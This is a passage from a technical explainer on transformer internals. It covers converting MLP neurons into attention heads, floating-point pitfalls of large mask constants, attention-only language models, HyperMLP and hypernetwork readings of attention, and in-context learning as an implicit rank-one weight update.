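Biases cause a further problem. If the constant coordinate of step 1 is part of the stream, normalisation divides it by a number that varies by position, so it isn't constant when a head reads it. One solution is to give the heads their own query and value biases, which Dong and colleagues include in their definition of a head. For a neuron with bias c, the query bias changes the bias token's score from −x · r to −(x · r + c). The value bias adds c w to every value, and an entry of −c w in the marker's row of W_OV brings the bias token's value back to zero.

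With these changes, Theorem 6 holds for normalised models. It still covers few current models, because most that use RMSNorm also use SwiGLU, whose units don't convert to attention heads. GPT-2 converts, but only approximately, because it uses GeLU.

### Writing the mask into the weights

The new heads need unusual masks, whereas standard code applies one causal mask to every head. Theorem 9 shows how a head can carry any mask in its own weights, to within an arbitrarily small error. First, add one more coordinate to the stream for each position, and put a 1 in the i-th of these at position i. Then add a block ΩΛ to W_QK, where Λ has a 1 for each permitted pair of positions and a 0 for each forbidden pair, and Ω is a large number. The score becomes

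x_i W_QK x_jᵀ + Ω Λ_ij

If Ω is much larger than the ordinary scores, softmax gives the forbidden positions almost no weight. For example, if all ordinary scores lie between −50 and 50 and there are 1,024 positions, any Ω above 100 + ln(1024 × 10¹⁰), or about 130, keeps the total weight of the forbidden positions below 10⁻¹⁰.

Huben and Morris's example for GPT-2 instead gives a constant of about 1.6 billion. The calculation mistakenly uses 8 for a norm it had bounded by 64. Using 64 throughout would make the constant even larger.

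A constant of this size doesn't work in single precision, the 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Near 1.6 billion, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 128 apart, so 1.6 billion plus 3 rounds to 1.6 billion. All the permitted scores become equal, and the head averages over the permitted positions. For a converted neuron, the gate is then 1/2 for every pre-activation between −64 and 64, and the MLP layer reduces to the linear map X W_in W_out / 2. In double precision the gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is too small to matter.

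A simple fix is to subtract Ω from the forbidden scores instead of adding it to the permitted ones. In exact arithmetic, the two versions give identical weights, because their scores differ by Ω across the whole row and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax. In single precision, only subtracting keeps the permitted scores intact. The table shows a neuron with a pre-activation of 2.

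| Method, in single precision | Score for itself | Score for the bias token | Score for another position | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mask | 0 | −2 | removed | 0.881, 0.119, 0 |
| Add 1.6 billion to permitted scores | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Subtract 1.6 billion from forbidden scores | 0 | −2 | −1.6 billion | 0.881, 0.119, 0 |

Subtracting Ω from the forbidden scores also works better with normalisation, which rescales the position coordinates by different amounts at different positions. Adding Ω to the permitted scores would raise them by unequal amounts, and these differences would be far larger than the ordinary scores. Subtraction leaves the permitted scores unchanged and keeps the forbidden ones hugely negative. The position coordinates still affect the divisor for the rest of the vector. Storing a small number in those coordinates instead of 1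 makes this effect negligible, but not zero.

Even then, such a head doesn't fit the standard format. A mask that limits each position to itself and the bias token needs a W_QK whose rank is about the number of positions. GPT-3 has 2,048 positions, but its heads allow a rank of only 128. Huben also expects that further training would disrupt these weights. Regularisation would shrink the large entries, and dropout, which randomly sets numbers to zero, would interfere with patterns that depend on single entries. For analysis, it is simpler to keep the masks in the code, as Theorem 6 does.

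### The cost in heads and in weights

GPT-3 has 96 heads in each attention layer and 49,152 neurons in each MLP layer. Converting each neuron to a head therefore adds 49,152 heads per layer, or 512 for every original head. Over the model's 96 layers, this adds about 4.7 million heads to the original 9,216.

The ratio of 512 to 1 in heads is only 2 to 1 in weights, as in the original model, because one original head has as many weights as 256 neurons. The head has four matrices of 12,288 × 128 weights, or 6.3 million in total, while a neuron has 24,576.

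Running the converted model with ordinary attention code would be very wasteful. With 2,048 positions, the code would compute about 206 billion scores for each converted MLP layer, although the layer has only about 100 million gates. Storing W_QK and W_OV as full matrices would take about 15 trillion numbers per layer, compared with 1.2 billion weights in the original MLP layer.

Theorems 7 and 8 cover the separate steps of Huben's earlier three-layer version, which takes slightly more heads. With GPT-3's rank limit of 128, the first linear map takes 384 heads and the second takes 96. The activation function still needs one head for each of the 49,152 neurons.

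Another conversion produces a much smaller transformer but achieves less. In *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, Kratsios and Furuya (2025) prove that an MLP that reads N positions at once can become a transformer of the same depth and width, with N heads per layer and at most twice as many nonzero weights. However, their transformer applies an activation function before each attention step, so it keeps the part of the MLP that Huben and Morris set out to remove. The proof therefore doesn't show that fewer heads could replace 49,152 neurons.

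### Does conversion help interpretability?

The construction has had little practical testing. Huben wrote code that computes an MLP layer and an ordinary attention layer both directly and in converted form, then compares the results. On random matrices with 20 positions and 30 dimensions, the largest differences were around 10⁻¹⁴ for the first version, with three attention layers, and around 10⁻¹³ for the version with one attention layer. Errors this small require double precision, so these tests couldn't have revealed the single-precision problem. Huben used an Ω of 1,000, left out layer normalisation and didn't test how errors build up over several layers. Nobody seems to have published a conversion of a trained model.

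When Huben first described the method, one commenter pointed out that the smallest GPT-2 would go from 12 heads per layer to about 3,000, and called this prohibitive for real models. Another thought the 250-fold increase made the result irrelevant in practice, and suggested training each kind of layer to imitate the other to find a more efficient conversion. Huben conceded that the construction was inefficient and saw no obvious way to reduce the number of heads, but hoped it would let researchers apply their tools for attention heads to MLP layers.

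How much this helps depends on what the tools measure, and many of them measure where a head attends. For example, HeadVis, a head-browsing tool described in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread, lets researchers sort heads by induction score, which is a head's average attention from a repeated token to the position it would copy from. A converted neuron can't attend to any earlier text position, so its induction score is always zero. Its attention pattern contains one number per position, the gate σ(x · r), which an analyst can already compute from the neuron's activation.

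Tools that examine W_OV give meaningful results for converted neurons, but these reduce to simple products such as r · w, which anyone can calculate without converting the model. Path expansion also works on the converted heads, but it works equally well on neurons with frozen gates. Freezing the gates also covers SwiGLU units and needs neither a bias token nor new masks. So the commenters seem to be right about practical use, although the number of heads is only part of the reason.

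Huben also speculated, with much less confidence than in the mathematics, that MLP layers might be harder to interpret simply because they contain about 500 times as many heads as attention layers do. If that were the whole explanation, a single neuron should be no harder to understand than a single attention head, and should even be easier, since it has only one read direction and one write direction.

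The evidence on single neurons doesn't support this. In the blind comparison by Ye and colleagues, the judge found a clear concept in only 8 of 50 neurons. Ordinary heads are far fewer, but they also tend to mix several roles, which makes them hard to interpret too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that sparse autoencoders split the outputs of attention layers into interpretable features, in models with up to 2 billion parameters. When the researchers used such features to inspect individual heads, they estimated that more than 90 per cent of heads perform several tasks. They looked at only the ten most prominent features of each head, so they may have missed further roles.

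Large numbers of units may also be less of an obstacle to interpretation than they once were. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used this to trace circuits automatically. If only a small share of neurons matters for a given computation, researchers don't have to inspect all 49,152 in a layer. This is compatible with a weaker version of Huben's conjecture, that the number of neurons held back researchers who had to study units by hand.

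Huben also proposed a direct test of whether the number of heads is what matters. If it is, a method that can interpret an attention-only model with 10,000 heads should do about as well on an ordinary transformer with 20 heads and MLP layers. The test would need tools that work on models whose head counts differ by several orders of magnitude, and no one appears to have tried it.

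## Training transformers without MLP layers

A converted transformer takes its weights from a model trained with MLP layers, so it doesn't show whether training with attention layers alone would reach a similar result. Researchers have tested this by moving the MLP layers' fixed keys and values into the attention heads, and by removing MLP layers altogether.

### Persistent vectors in place of MLP layers

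Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, gave each head N extra keys and N extra values. The model learns these persistent vectors in training, and they don't depend on the text. If they form the rows of M_K and M_V, then, leaving out the position encoding,

K = [X W_K ; M_K]

V = [X W_V ; M_V]

h(x_i) = softmax(x_i W_Q Kᵀ / √d_head) V W_O

One softmax covers both groups, so any weight on the persistent vectors reduces the weight on the text. In the first worked example, the exponentials of the scores were 3 and 1, and the head added (3, 0). If we add a persistent key whose score has an exponential of 4, with a value that W_O maps to (0, 2), the weights become 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2, and the head adds (1.5, 1).

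With these persistent vectors, the researchers could drop the MLP layers with little or no loss in performance. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, their model with 114 million parameters scored 0.98 bits per character, the same as a standard transformer with 209 million. On text8, a similar test, it did slightly worse, scoring 1.08 compared with 1.07. Using separate softmaxes for the text and the persistent vectors gave worse results than using a joint softmax.

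This experiment relocated the MLP layers' weights, so it did not test whether a model needs those weights. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried N = 0, which removes the MLP layers without replacing them, and the model did poorly. But it had only 38 million parameters, a third of the original number, so one would expect it to do worse anyway.

### Three ways to match two models

Ndubuaku and colleagues designed their study to separate these explanations. They trained attention-only and standard models with 6 to 87 million parameters on up to 105 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model. The main corpus, SYNTH, is synthetic text with a lot of worked reasoning.

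Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.693 nats. If one model's loss is lower than another's by δ, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the correct tokens is higher by a factor of exp(δ). This factor is 1.6 for a difference of 0.47 nats and 1.006 for a difference of 0.006 nats.

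The table compares the main attention-only model with three standard models after 105 billion tokens. Compute is in billions of operations per training token.

| Model | Layers with attention | Parameters | Compute | Loss | Lead over attention-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 20 | 24.1M | 0.40 | 2.069 | |
| Standard, equal depth | 20 | 87.1M | 0.72 | 1.598 | 0.470 |
| Standard, equal compute | 9 | 43M | 0.39 | 1.806 | 0.263 |
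| Standard, equal parameters | 4 | 24.1M | 0.20 | 2.065 | about 0.006 |

A comparison at equal depth favours the standard model, because removing the MLP layers removes 72 per cent of the attention-only model's parameters. A comparison at equal compute also favours the standard model, because attention compares each position with all earlier ones, which takes computation but no parameters. At equal parameter count, the attention-only model can use the freed weights for more layers. An MLP layer here has 12d² weights and an attention layer has 3d², so one standard block has as many weights as five attention-only blocks.

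Most of the penalty for removing MLP layers therefore came from having fewer weights. But the attention-only model needed twice the compute and five times the depth to catch up. Ndubuaku and colleagues think such models could be useful when memory is scarcer than compute (as on phones), when a simple architecture makes analysis easier, and when the text contains a lot of worked reasoning.

The gap of 0.006 comes from two pairs of runs with matching random seeds, which gave 0.0055 and 0.0054. In a third pair, the attention-only model did better by 0.049 because the standard model became unstable near the end of training. It is reasonable to exclude this pair, since the unstable run had stayed within 0.002 nats of another standard run until step 99,000 of about 100,000. If we include it, the attention-only models do better on average. Either way, the difference is much smaller than 0.26.

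The gap also shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats at 5 billion tokens, with each type under its own best optimizer, to 0.019 at 30 billion. The size of the drop depends on the optimizer. The gap fell from 0.029 to 0.019 with Muon for both types, and from 0.068 to 0.015 with AdamW for both. Among models of different sizes trained on 31.5 billion tokens, the gap stayed near 0.02 for all but the smallest. But even the largest model in the study is smaller than the smallest GPT-2.

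### Where the remaining gap lies

Every SYNTH document has a query, a reasoning trace and an answer, so the researchers could measure the gap separately for each part. A positive gap means the standard model did better.

| | Query | Reasoning | Answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 5.8% | 57.2% | 35.9% | 100% |
| Gap after 31 billion tokens | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Gap after 105 billion tokens | 0.038 | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.0025 |

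By the end of training, the attention-only model did worse than the model with MLP layers only on queries. Queries have little earlier text to draw on, so the researchers infer that MLP layers help when knowledge has to come from the weights. At 31 billion tokens, the gap was less concentrated in queries than the researchers suggest, because queries are so short that they accounted for only about a quarter of it. The figures also have no error estimates and come from documents almost all of which both models had seen in training.

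Before measuring, Ndubuaku and colleagues had registered a prediction that the gap would be largest on the answers to memorisation exercises. But by 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model led on those answers too. They then revised their account, reasoning that ordinary web text mostly consists of passages with little to copy from, and predicted that a matched pair trained on the web corpus FineWeb-Edu would show a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats. They measured a gap of 0.040 nats.

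Fixing a number in advance makes this better evidence than another after-the-fact explanation. But the test used only one pair of models, and its lower limit was easy to meet, since the gap on SYNTH with similar training was already about 0.02. The more informative result is that the gap doubled on text that depends more on stored knowledge.

An attention-only model may do badly near the start of a text because it can compute so little there, even if its weights hold the relevant facts. When a text has only one token, every head must give that token a weight of 1. Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that the network then applies fixed matrices, with one normalisation divisor per layer as the only nonlinear step. A lack of stored knowledge may also contribute, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

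The benchmark results are also hard to interpret. On SciQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored 74 per cent and the standard model of equal size scored 66. On LAMBADA, the last-word test that Jaiswal and colleagues also used, the attention-only model scored 11 per cent and the standard model 13. The researchers treat LAMBADA as a test of recall for models trained on SYNTH, but the equal-depth standard model, which had by far the lowest loss, also scored only 11 per cent. When the models were trained on web text instead, the attention-only model scored higher, with 20 per cent against 18. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that whether a task tests recall depends on the model's training data.

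### Can attention layers store facts?

If a model without MLP layers has learned facts, its attention weights must store them. To look for where, Ndubuaku and colleagues tracked the stable rank of each weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Stable rank measures how evenly a matrix uses its directions. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, and three equal values give 3.

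The query and key matrices settled in the first quarter of training. Matrices that write to the residual stream kept gaining stable rank for much longer. These were W_out in standard models and the attention output matrix W_O in attention-only models. The researchers take this as a sign that storage moves to W_O when there are no MLP layers. That is plausible, but a rise in stable rank doesn't show what a matrix stores. Changing W_O and checking which facts disappear would be a more direct test.

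*Physics of Language Models (2024)* provides stronger evidence that attention can store facts. It trained GPT-2 models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of information about the people each model had learned. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without MLP layers. Architectures differed when each fact appeared only 100 times. Attention layers can therefore hold as much knowledge per weight as MLP layers, at least for facts that come up often.

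Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found a much larger role for MLP layers. They kept the MLP layers but froze their weights at random starting values. The model then learned only 19 per cent of about 262,000 random associations, whereas a fully trained model learned all of them. The model with frozen MLP layers still retrieved values from earlier in the text with 100 per cent accuracy.

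Freezing the MLP layers also halved the number of trainable weights, but this explains only part of the drop in storage, since storage per trainable weight fell from 2.98 bits to 1.13. Unlike the model trained by Ndubuaku and colleagues, this model had no extra attention layers to compensate. The two results are compatible if attention can take over the storage when it has enough weights and training.

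### Other evidence, and the authors' commercial interest

An academic group had reached a similar result a year earlier on ordinary web text. In *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared an attention-only model of 122 million parameters with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The attention-only model was slightly worse on five of six language measures and better on the sixth. Its loss on WikiText, one of the five, was 4.19, compared with 4.13 for GPT-2. GPT-2's losses also fell faster during training. A 2026 textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, repeats this comparison but doesn't add an independent one.

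The closest follow-up to the 2026 study is *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (Tomar, 2026), which trained small decoders to find the part of an image that a phrase describes. On the one dataset where removing the MLP layers clearly hurt, accuracy fell from 27.5 to 27.0 per cent, and doubling the number of attention layers more than made up for the loss. But these decoders worked on the outputs of a large pretrained model that kept its own MLP layers. Nobody seems to have repeated the language experiment independently.

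Replication would be useful partly because Ndubuaku and colleagues work for Cactus Compute, a company that builds small models for phones and has an interest in the result. When the company released a 26-million-parameter model without MLP layers, Ndubuaku wrote in *Needle* that MLP parameters are "wasted at this scale" for tasks where the input supplies the facts. Its successor, Cactus Compute's *Needle 2*, adds a lighter kind of MLP, built around a fixed matrix, and a separate key-value memory that it looks up by short sequences of tokens. The company has released the study's code and checkpoints, so others can check the measurements.

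### What attention-only models offer interpretability

Ndubuaku and colleagues prove two short propositions about their layers:

1. With the attention pattern fixed, a layer's update is a linear function of the normalised residual stream.
2. Before W_O, each head's output at a position is a weighted average of the value vectors x_j W_V that it can attend to.

Both follow from the formula for a head and also hold for heads in standard transformers. But without MLP layers they describe the entire model, so path expansion covers the whole network, with no neuron gates to freeze. However, parity required more depth, which increases the number of paths. With 8 heads in each of 20 layers, there are 9²⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁹.

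The second proposition limits what a head can produce in one step. If the attended values are (4, 0) and (0, 0), the head can produce (3, 0) or (1, 0) but not (5, 0) or (0, 1). The researchers conclude that a layer can only select and move content that is present in the context. However, W_V and W_O are learned and can turn that content into something else. The head in Elhage and colleagues' toy model made "mind" more likely after "keep … in", although "mind" appeared nowhere in the text. Without MLP layers, the output-value matrices are the natural place to look for such associations.

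A similar loss also doesn't mean that training found the heads that Huben and Morris constructed. The attention-only model has 160 heads, each with one attention pattern, so it could contain at most 160 converted neurons. The standard model of equal size has 8,192 hidden units, which are SwiGLU units and don't convert exactly. The attention-only model must therefore reach nearly the same loss by some other computation, which the study didn't trace. Circuits that researchers find in such a model may not exist in a standard transformer, even one that predicts text equally well.

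## Reading an attention head as an MLP with weights from the context

Huben and Morris turned MLP neurons into attention heads. One can also do the reverse and read an attention head as an MLP layer. This works for any softmax head and needs no bias token or special mask, but the resulting MLP layer has different weights for every text.

### One hidden unit for each position

In the common form of the two layers, a head computes its keys and values from the text. Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, treat these keys and values as the weight matrices of an MLP layer:

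W₁(X) = W_QK Xᵀ

W₂(X) = X W_OV

h(x_i) = softmax(x_i W₁(X)) W₂(X)

Here X contains only the positions that position i can attend to, so the formula needs no mask. For each of these positions, W₁ has one column and W₂ has one row. Position j is therefore a hidden unit with read vector W_QK x_jᵀ and write vector x_j W_OV, and its attention score is the unit's pre-activation.

The earlier example used a head with ln 3 in the lower-left corner of W_QK and a diagonal W_OV with entries 1 and 2, applied to two positions with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a third token with vector (1, 1) gives the layer a third unit. The table shows what the head computes at position 3.

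| Hidden unit | Read vector | Write vector | Pre-activation | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (0, 1.099) | (1, 0) | 1.099 | 3/7 |
| Position 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 1/7 |
| Position 3 | (0, 1.099) | (1, 2) | 1.099 | 3/7 |

The weighted write vectors add up to (0.857, 1.143). The third token leaves the first two units unchanged, so a language model can store each token's key and value once and reuse them for all later tokens. With rotary embeddings, a unit's read vector also depends on its distance from the querying position.

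*Linear-Time Global Visual Modeling without Explicit Attention* (He, Han and Huang, 2026) gives the same reading for image models and uses it to explain why attention needs so much more computation as the number of positions grows. Doubling the number of positions doubles both the number of vectors that pass through the layer and the layer's width, so the computation quadruples.

These units have much less freedom than ordinary neurons because all the units of a head derive their read and write vectors from the token vectors through the same two matrices, whereas training sets each neuron's vectors separately. As with neurons, the sign of r · w shows whether a unit strengthens or cancels what it reads. For position j, r · w is x_j W_OV W_QK x_jᵀ, which is 2.197 for the third unit above. Since this is positive, attending to position 3 changes the querying position's vector in a way that would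 raise its score for position 3 in a later head with a similar query-key matrix. This follows from the formulas and is not a published result.

### Ranks, adapters and extra tokens

Lu and Yang use the MLP form to explain several practical findings about attention. The rank of W_OV limits the directions a head can write in, while the rank of W_QK limits only what the head can use to set its attention weights. They conclude that a designer with a limited number of parameters should shrink the query and key matrices before the value and output matrices.

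The same reasoning applies to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding low-rank matrices to its weights. A rank-r addition on the value and output side lets the head write in up to r new directions. An addition on the query and key side only redistributes weight among the existing write vectors.

The MLP form also covers register tokens, extra learned tokens that some models append to the input. Each one adds a hidden unit. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' persistent vectors also add hidden units, but each has a separately learned key and value instead of deriving both from a single vector, as a register token does.

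The first two points follow from the ranks of W_QK and W_OV alone, so an analyst could reach them without reading the head as an MLP. They also don't show which matrices to shrink. Lu and Yang trained small language models with a short convolution over neighbouring positions, and compressed either the query and key side or the value and output side. With softmax, compressing the query and key side gave the lower loss (3.104 against 3.138), as they predicted, but when ReLU replaced softmax, compressing the value and output side did (3.132 against 3.176). The prediction did better on a synthetic task that requires compressing a sequence, where shrinking the value and output side hurt performance more with both functions.

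Another part of the analysis applies only to ReLU attention. ReLU gives zero weight to every position with a negative score, so each query selects a subset of the hidden units, as in a ReLU MLP. For a fixed text, the boundary between queries that select a given position and queries that don't is a flat surface in the space of query vectors. Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so this analysis doesn't describe the heads of an ordinary language model.

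### HyperMLP

In an ordinary head, each hidden unit belongs to one position. Lu and Yang regard this as an unnecessary limit and designed an attention layer, HyperMLP, whose hidden units can combine several positions. They insert two learned matrices, R₁ and R₂, with a row and a column for every position:

W₁(X) = W_QK Xᵀ R₁

W₂(X) = R₂ᵀ X W_OV

Column i of R₁ specifies the mixture of positions that supplies unit i's read vector, and column i of R₂ does the same for its write vector. For efficiency, each matrix is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a rank-16 matrix, and the current token sets the strength of the rank-16 matrix.

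A unit can then read one token and write another. For example, its read vector might come from "Harry" and its write vector from the next token, "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, it activates the unit, which writes "Potter", so a single layer can do the copying. An ordinary transformer does this with an induction head, which needs two layers. A convolution over neighbouring positions is enough to create this offset between the read and write vectors, and HyperMLP includes one by default. In Lu and Yang's tests, adding just a convolution to plain softmax attention raised accuracy at recalling pairs in the context from 83.7 to 99.99 per cent, which fits this explanation.

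HyperMLP differs from ordinary attention in other ways too:

1. It counts positions backwards from the current token, so the third unit always starts from the token two places back. Lu and Yang call this the lag layout.
2. It replaces softmax with ReLU, after dividing the scores by the length of the score vector.
3. It adds sigmoid gates between W_Q and W_K and between W_V and W_O.
4. It uses only two heads, and it shrinks the query and key matrices to a quarter or an eighth of their usual rank to pay for the additions.

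A variant called HyperGLU computes two sets of scores. One selects the units and the other scales them, much as a gated MLP multiplies two projections of its input.

Lu and Yang compared the designs on MAD, a set of six synthetic tasks including recall and selective copying, and on small GPT-2-style language models. All the models in the table have the same parameter budget. The losses come from samples of the training data.

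| Attention layer | MAD average | Language-model loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with rotary embeddings | 72.4 | 3.067 |
| Softmax with rotary embeddings and convolution | 80.2 | 3.047 |
| ReLU with rotary embeddings and convolution | 80.5 | 3.048 |
| HyperMLP without mixing of positions | 66.8 | 3.083 |
| HyperMLP | 81.0 | 2.996 |
| HyperMLP without convolution | 80.6 | 3.013 |
| HyperGLU | 81.1 | 2.987 |

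The HyperMLP paper emphasises the rise from 66.8 to 81.0 when the mixing matrices are added. But the version without them also lacks rotary embeddings, so the matrices also supply much of the model's information about word order. Softmax attention with rotary embeddings and a convolution is a fairer baseline, and HyperMLP beats it by less than one point on the synthetic tasks and by 0.05 nats in language modelling. The language modelling gain doesn't depend on the convolution, since HyperMLP without one still has a lower loss than both softmax models.

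The lag layout was essential. In larger versions without the parameter limit, counting positions from the start of the text instead lowered the MAD average from 81.8 to 46.3 and raised the loss from 3.05 to 4.36.

Lu and Yang also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and ranked eight designs on sixteen benchmark measures. HyperGLU's average rank was 1.88, compared with 4.22 for softmax attention. It scored 36.6 per cent on the harder ARC science questions, against 28.0 for softmax attention, but did worse on Winogrande, with 53.1 against 55.2. At 340 million parameters, the average ranks were 2.31 for HyperGLU, 2.97 for HyperMLP and 5.28 for softmax attention. Neither new design can use FlashAttention, the optimised code that makes ordinary attention fast. Lu and Yang leave tests at the size of leading models to future work.

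These results support the design, but they provide little evidence about how existing heads work. The design would also make interpretation harder, because once the mixing matrices combine positions, a unit's activation no longer shows how strongly the model attends to a particular token.

The WeightFormer image classifiers, built by He and colleagues, change attention in the opposite way, by giving the weights that come from the input a fixed size. One method derives these weights from XᵀX, a d × d matrix that sums over all positions. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, adding such weights to a small convolutional network raised accuracy from 73.3 to 76.8 per cent. A WeightFormer model with 27 million parameters reached 81.3 per cent and processed large images almost four times as fast as an attention-based model with 22 million parameters, which reached 79.8 per cent.

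He and colleagues conclude that a model can combine information from a whole image without explicit attention weights, and their result supports this for classification. But a fixed-size summary computes a different function from an attention head, which keeps a separate unit for every token. Language models also often have to retrieve one particular earlier token exactly, which image classification doesn't require.

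### The attention weights across heads as a code

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, group the terms of an attention layer by pairs of positions. Write A^h for the attention pattern of head h and W_OV^h for its output-value matrix. At position i, the layer adds

Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij x_j W_OV^h = Σ_j x_j M_ij, with M_ij = Σ_h A^h_ij W_OV^h

For given attention weights, the matrix M_ij is the whole effect of position j on position i. The weights that the H heads give to this pair determine M_ij, and Schug and colleagues call these H numbers a latent code. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, turns the code into M_ij, which then acts on x_j. The regrouping is exact and covers softmax attention.

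For example, suppose one head copies its input, so its W_OV is the identity matrix, and a second head swaps the two coordinates. If the first head gives a pair of positions the weight 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, M has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and it maps (2, 0) to (1.8, 0.2). With the code (0.1, 0.9), the same input maps to (0.2, 1.8). The same two heads can therefore mostly copy the vector at one position and mostly swap the coordinates of the vector at another.

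The frozen gates of an MLP layer form a similar code, with one entry per neuron instead of one per head. Each entry scales a rank-one matrix.

### Decoding the subtask

If the code selects an operation, it should reveal which one the model is carrying out. Schug and colleagues tested this on functions from fuzzy logic, where variables lie between 0 and 1, "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not x" is 1 − x. Each function joins several terms with "or". For example, if x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the term "x₁ and not x₂" equals 0.8, the term "not x₁ and x₂" equals 0.1, and joining them with "or" gives 0.8.

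The researchers trained small transformers to infer a function from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. The training data left out some combinations of the functions' terms but included each term in other combinations. For the unseen combinations, the researchers recorded how strongly the final token attended to itself in every head. These attention weights formed a code from which a linear classifier could identify the function's terms. The codes also clustered by term, and the value of the correct answer only partly explained the clusters.

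This shows that the code contains information about the subtask, but not that it selects the operation. The heads compute their attention weights from the residual stream, which must contain information about the function at the final token for the model to answer correctly. A more direct test would be to copy the code from one task into another and check whether the answer changes to match.

Schug and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their variant, HYLA, combines the value and output matrices across heads and puts a ReLU between them. It also normalises the code across heads instead of across positions. Neither change adds parameters. As the researchers withheld more combinations from training, performance on those combinations fell less for HYLA than for softmax or linear attention. This advantage depended on both changes. None of the models could handle functions made of terms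 absent from training.

They also tested the models on a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing a 3 × 3 grid of panels. Each panel holds four numbers from 0 to 7, and each number follows one of eight rules along its row. The models had to apply combinations of rules that were not in the training data. Performance improved with more data and larger networks, and the researchers report that the code came to predict which operations the network performed. In slides for the paper, Schug and colleagues say that strengthening the hypernetwork mechanism improves performance on new combinations and that disrupting the mechanism worsens it.

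HYLA might do better simply because an activation function between the value and output matrices makes any attention layer more powerful, as Kim and colleagues found with image classifiers. But the three kinds of attention performed about equally well on combinations that appeared in the fuzzy-logic training data, which counts against this explanation.

### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

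The context supplies the weights of the attention head, and it also affects the MLP layer that follows. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a context has exactly the same effect as changing that layer's weights in a certain way. The aim is to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt although its weights stay the same.

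The derivation takes two lines. It uses column vectors, as they do. Let a be the vector that the MLP layer would receive at some position without the context, and let a + d be the vector it receives with the context. If W is the layer's first weight matrix, we want a matrix U for which

W(a + d) = (W + U) a

This requires U a = W d, and one solution is

U = W d aᵀ / (a · a)

because aᵀa equals a · a, which cancels the denominator. U is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The layer's activation function and second matrix then receive the same numbers as before and give the same output.

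For example, let a = (2, 0) and d = (0, 1), and let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). With the context, the layer computes W(2, 1) = (4, 10). Here W d = (2, 4), so U has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and W + U has rows (2, 2) and (5, 4). Without the context, W + U maps (2, 0) to the same result, (4, 10).

Many other matrices would also work. In the example, the second column of U could contain any numbers, because the second entry of a is zero. Dherin and colleagues prove that their U is the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. It also leaves W's output unchanged for every vector at right angles to a. They call the change to W implicit because the computer never carries it out and the model processes the context as usual.

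They checked the identity on a ten-layer transformer they had trained to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Replacing the context with modified weights changed the layer outputs by about one part in a million. This confirms that rounding errors stay small over ten layers, but it isn't evidence about learning, because the identity also holds for a model with random weights.

### Skip connections, normalisation and gates

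A skip connection also carries the vector a + d directly to the output, so U alone is not enough. If the modified layer receives only a, the skip connection leaves out d. In the example, it would contribute (2, 0) instead of (2, 1). Adding d to the bias at the end of the MLP layer corrects this. Dherin and colleagues compare this correction to a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour.

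Their version for skip connections left the original residual vector out of the MLP layer's input. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, corrected this and extended the result to every position, every layer and models that normalise each layer's input. They write f for the MLP layer's full input without the context and g for its full input with it, both after normalisation. The change to the weights is then

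U = W (g − f) fᵀ / (f · f)

The change to the bias uses the unnormalised vectors, because the skip connection bypasses normalisation. Innocenti and Achour found close agreement in five-layer transformers trained on linear regression, with and without LayerNorm.

Many current models have gated MLP layers and no biases. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers these as well. A gated layer multiplies its input by two separate matrices, so each needs its own rank-one change, built from the same formula. Gating prevents the exact conversion of a neuron to a head, but the identity here still holds because it involves only the linear step before the activation function.

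Gemma models lack this bias, so the method instead changes the gains that scale the MLP layer's output. Each gain has to change by the missing entry of the skip connection divided by the corresponding MLP output. If the missing entry is 0.5 and the output is 0.001, the gain changes by 500. If the output is zero, there is no solution.

They tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using a prompt that asked for a Mars weather forecast written as if by a slightly annoyed robot. At each step, they put the effect of the prompt and the text generated so far into the weights, then had the model predict the next token without the context. In 32-bit arithmetic, the modified model produced the same tokens as the original. In less precise 16-bit arithmetic, it matched 87.5 per cent of them, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 98 per cent.

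This procedure doesn't save any computation. Finding the new weights requires running the original model on the full context and recording the output of every layer, and the weights are valid for only one token.

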